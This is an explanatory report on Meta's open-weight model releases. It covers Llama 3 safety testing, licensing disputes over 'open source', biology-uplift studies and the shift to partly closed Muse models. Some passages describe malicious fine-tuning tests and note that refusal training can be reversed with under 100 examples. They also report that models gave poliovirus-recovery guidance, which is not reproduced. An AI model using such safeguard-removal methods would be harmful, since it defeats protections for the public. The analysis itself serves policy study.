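The Llama Team does not describe retraining Llama 3 to be as harmful as possible and then measuring what the retrained model could do. That has since become the obvious test for an open-weight model, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats it as necessary for assessing the worst case.

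*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes such a test, which OpenAI ran on its own open-weight model, gpt-oss. Malicious training improved the model's performance, especially in biology, but on average it still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. The researchers concluded that the release might add some biological risk without significantly advancing what the best models could do. The comparison does not account for the monitoring that a closed model like o3 allows, but the test at least examined the model that a malicious user would have. Meta's published account of its biological study does not make clear whether Meta did the same.

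Attempts to make refusals permanent have mostly failed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), researchers have reversed the available techniques by training a model on fewer than 100 examples. Casper and colleagues think that enough training can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at best make removing them tedious and expensive. Bengio and colleagues add that attackers may be able to find weaknesses in closed models by studying similar open ones.

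Later evidence on biology is mixed. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) report that Llama 3.1 405B and two closed models all gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They argue that reassuring assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, meaning the practical skill that people supposedly can't learn from written instructions. Their study had no control group and nobody followed the guidance in a laboratory, so it doesn't measure uplift, but it does cast doubt on Meta's conclusion about the same model. The closed models' answers, however, support Meta's argument that Llama added little to what was already available.

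Results from trials with people vary by task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%, but novices with and without them scored about the same on a long-form virology test. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, people with models got further through most of the procedures but were no more likely to finish them. A pooled analysis estimated that people with models succeeded at a typical task about 1.4 times as often as those without, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

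Even with better measurements, a developer would still have to decide how much uplift is too much. Tse and colleagues observe that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models, so there is no agreed test result at which Meta should have withheld the weights.

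## Meta's release strategy and who set it

Without an agreed threshold, Meta's management had to decide for itself which models to publish. On 18 April 2024, the day Meta released the first Llama 3 models and three months before it released the strongest one, Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was inclined towards open release because it would be good for both the community and Meta. He also said that Meta had not committed to releasing every model, and that it would hold one back if the model's abilities changed so much that publishing it seemed irresponsible.

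### From a research licence to public downloads

Meta was more cautious with the first Llama. In February 2023 it offered the model, in four sizes of up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access, under a licence that barred commercial use. Meta said this was partly to prevent misuse. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and anyone could then download them. Meta asked websites to take copies down, with little effect. In June, two US senators wrote to Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risks before the release.

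In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use as well as research. It published three sizes and delayed a fourth, with 34 billion parameters, because it had not had time to red-team that model sufficiently. A month after the release, van der Maaten made his remark about letting the community find a model's problems, so he was defending a policy Meta had already adopted.

Meta made the last of its Llama 3 releases on 23 July 2024 and published two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025.

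### The licence and the words "open source"

Meta let people use, alter and redistribute the largest Llama 3 model free of charge, on four main conditions:

- Any company with more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needed separate permission, which Meta could refuse.
- Anyone who distributed the model or a product containing it had to display the words "Built with Llama". If they used Llama or its output to train another model and distributed that, its name had to begin with "Llama".
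- Users had to follow Meta's acceptable use policy, which ruled out military applications and weapons development, among other things.
- Anyone who sued Meta claiming that Llama infringed their intellectual property lost the right to use it.

The 700-million limit affected only a handful of companies, most of them Meta's competitors. For nearly everyone else, it mattered more that the July 2024 licence allowed people to use Llama 3's output to improve other language models, which the April licence had forbidden. A developer could now use the 405-billion-parameter model to write training examples for a smaller one.

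The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objects to Meta's use of the term. Its definition bars licences from discriminating against any person, group or field of activity. The limit on large companies breaks the rule on groups, and the acceptable use policy breaks the rule on fields of activity. From September 2024, Meta also refused to license its new image-reading Llama models to people and companies based in the European Union, an even plainer breach of the rule on groups.

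In October 2024, the OSI published a separate definition for AI, which requires a developer to release the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Llama 3 doesn't meet this definition either, because Meta described its data only in broad terms. Meta replied that there is no single definition of open-source AI and that the older ones don't fit today's models. This is a reasonable answer to the demand for information about data, since ordinary software has no training data, but a poor one to the complaint about the licence, because a limit on who may use a product works the same way for weights as for code.

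The label can also affect a company's legal duties. As Kitson (2026) explains in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risks. The Act presumes such risks in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Training the largest Llama 3 model took almost four times that amount, so the exemption would probably not have covered it, whatever its licence.

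### Who spoke for the policy and who decided it

Several people at Meta made the public case for Llama. Ahmad Al-Dahle ran the generative AI organisation and announced its models, and Joe Spisak, a product director, presented them to developers. Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, was its best-known advocate of open AI. Joelle Pineau headed FAIR, which had long published its research. In the week Llama 4 came out, Fortune (2025) reported that she was stepping down, and LeCun announced his departure in November 2025.

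These people had influence, but the final decision was very likely Zuckerberg's. In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026, he writes that the chief executives of all the leading AI companies have "extensive authority over model releases". He calls Meta founder-controlled and says that no one, including himself, should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. He therefore announces that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. If the board needed to be given this power in 2026, it presumably did not have it when Meta published Llama 3.

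The new arrangement is a real check, but it is limited because Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholders' votes and can decide who sits on the board.

Van der Maaten describes his part in Llama 3 as technical, and his website does not mention release decisions. A technical co-lead could still affect a release by telling executives what a model can do or warning them that it isn't ready. Neither his website nor the Llama 3 paper shows whether he did, and his defence of Llama 2 isn't evidence that he did.

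### From Llama to Muse

Llama 4 had a disappointing reception, and in the summer of 2025 Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI work under a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Its head, Alexandr Wang, had been chief executive of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. According to Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset*, which cites Reuters, Meta hired him under a $14.3 billion deal and offered some engineers hundreds of millions of dollars.

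On 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg published the letter saying Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. He told investors the same day that some models were becoming too large for most other people to use, so publishing them might mainly help competitors. He added that approaching superintelligence would raise different safety concerns.

The group's first model was Muse Spark, which Meta presented in *Introducing Muse Spark* on 8 April 2026. Meta kept the weights private. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes this as a pivot away from the open-weights strategy. The change was partly temporary. In August, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models", and by mid-October it had both open and closed models:

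| Model | Released in 2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Open, under the Apache 2.0 licence |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Early September | Closed at release |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | Closed |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Open, under Meta's own licence |

Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as distilled from Muse, meaning that Meta trained it to imitate that larger model. Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026), confirms that it has a standard OSI-approved licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model, whatever the size of their company. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the programmer Willison (2026) calls the licence a step up from the "janky Llama licenses of old".

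Axios's *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta had also promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Meta took just over nine weeks to do so. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies that version as Muse Spark Open. By then Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3. According to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the company would not say whether it planned to publish that model's weights.

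Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, about twice as many as the largest Llama 3 model, and uses 42 billion of them for each token. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta reports running it on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. At two bytes per weight the model would need about 1,630 gigabytes, so it fits only in compressed form. Still, running it on two desktop computers weakens Zuckerberg's earlier argument to investors about models becoming too large for other people to use.

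The licence for Muse Spark Open resembles the one for Llama 3. Lambert (2026) lists its main conditions in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. Products must display "Built with Muse", users must follow an acceptable use policy, and a company that earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement to deploy the model in its products. That limit affects many more companies than Llama 3's limit of 700 million users did. The conditions also apply to the model's output, so it is unclear whether a developer can safely train another model on that output. Lambert expects many people to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only serious violations.

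### Commercial calculation or caution

Zuckerberg gave investors a commercial reason and a safety reason for holding models back, and there is some evidence for each.

Meta's commercial reason to withhold weights became stronger as it began to sell access to its models, which it had not relied on doing in 2024. According to *Muse Wonder*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Cheeky Pint, Meta offers its best models through a service for developers and a coding tool, and reserves the most capable version for the tool's subscribers. If it published the weights, other companies could sell access to the same model. Meta has also spent far more on the technology. In the same episode, Zuckerberg recalls committing something like $100 billion or $200 billion before he had seen the models.

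In his August essay, he writes that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". He uses this to argue against slowing down American companies, but by the same reasoning, Meta has a motive to keep its newest model private.

Meta gave up less of a lead when it published Muse Spark Open. Lambert ranks the model behind two Chinese ones, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, released in July and August. He also finds that developers adopt Western open models far more often than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, so Meta could expect to win users with a model that was not the best available. Fortune (2026) reports that Zuckerberg presented open release as critical to challenging Chinese developers.

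European law may be another motive. Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, observes that the AI Act's exemption rewards this kind of split between open and closed models. This would explain Muse Glimmer better than Muse Spark Open, whose limits on commercial use would probably disqualify it from the exemption.

eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reports that Meta cited safety concerns when it declined to release Muse Spark's weights. Before publishing Muse Spark Open, Meta gave it extra safety training, tested it for the most severe risks and found that it met the company's thresholds for release. The thresholds matter more than the extra training, which users can undo. They at least give Meta a stated reason to withhold a model that fails to meet them.

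According to Kitson's paraphrase of a Bloomberg report, Wang said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for reasons of "security and performance". This is compatible with both explanations.

Zuckerberg's essay makes caution look less important. He explains the return to open models by saying that the new group is now "up and running", and describes no safety problem that Meta had solved since April. On biological and chemical weapons, he writes that people have rarely made serious use of the existing means of causing harm, and that Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to appear. Any such adjustment would come too late for models whose weights were already published.

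He also writes that the most dangerous course would be for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Two months later, Meta withheld the weights of its own best model, Muse Wonder. Customers can use the model, so this doesn't quite contradict what he wrote, but it is much closer to the approach of the companies he criticised than to his own policy for Llama 3.

The pattern of releases fits either motive, because a company worried about danger and a company worried about competitors would both publish weaker models and keep the strongest. Cases where the two motives would lead to different decisions are more useful. When Meta delayed the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, it published a larger one on the same day, so it had little to gain commercially from the delay, which suggests caution. The licence limit on companies with 700 million users looks like competition,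 because those companies were among the best equipped to use the model safely. Both motives therefore played a part, but the change in Meta's business explains the timing of the turn in 2025 and 2026 better than any danger the company has publicly identified.

### Van der Maaten's move to Anthropic

Van der Maaten left Meta around the time of the reorganisation. His website says he now works at Anthropic on post-training for Claude, a family of models whose weights Anthropic does not publish. The site gives no date or reason for the move.

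Keenable's *Meta absorbed the largest frontier-lab talent flow since 2025* (2026) dates his move to August 2025, citing Business Insider. It is an automatically generated list of researchers who changed companies, and Keenable warns that its lists may contain errors. August could be when he moved or when the move was announced. The date is plausible, since he was still at Meta when he gave his conference keynote in June.

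Van der Maaten left in August 2025, just after Zuckerberg's statement about being careful with open source, but the timing doesn't show why he left. Many researchers moved between AI companies that summer. Keenable lists nine moves in June alone, including Rohan Anil's from Meta to Anthropic, which happened before Zuckerberg published his letter.
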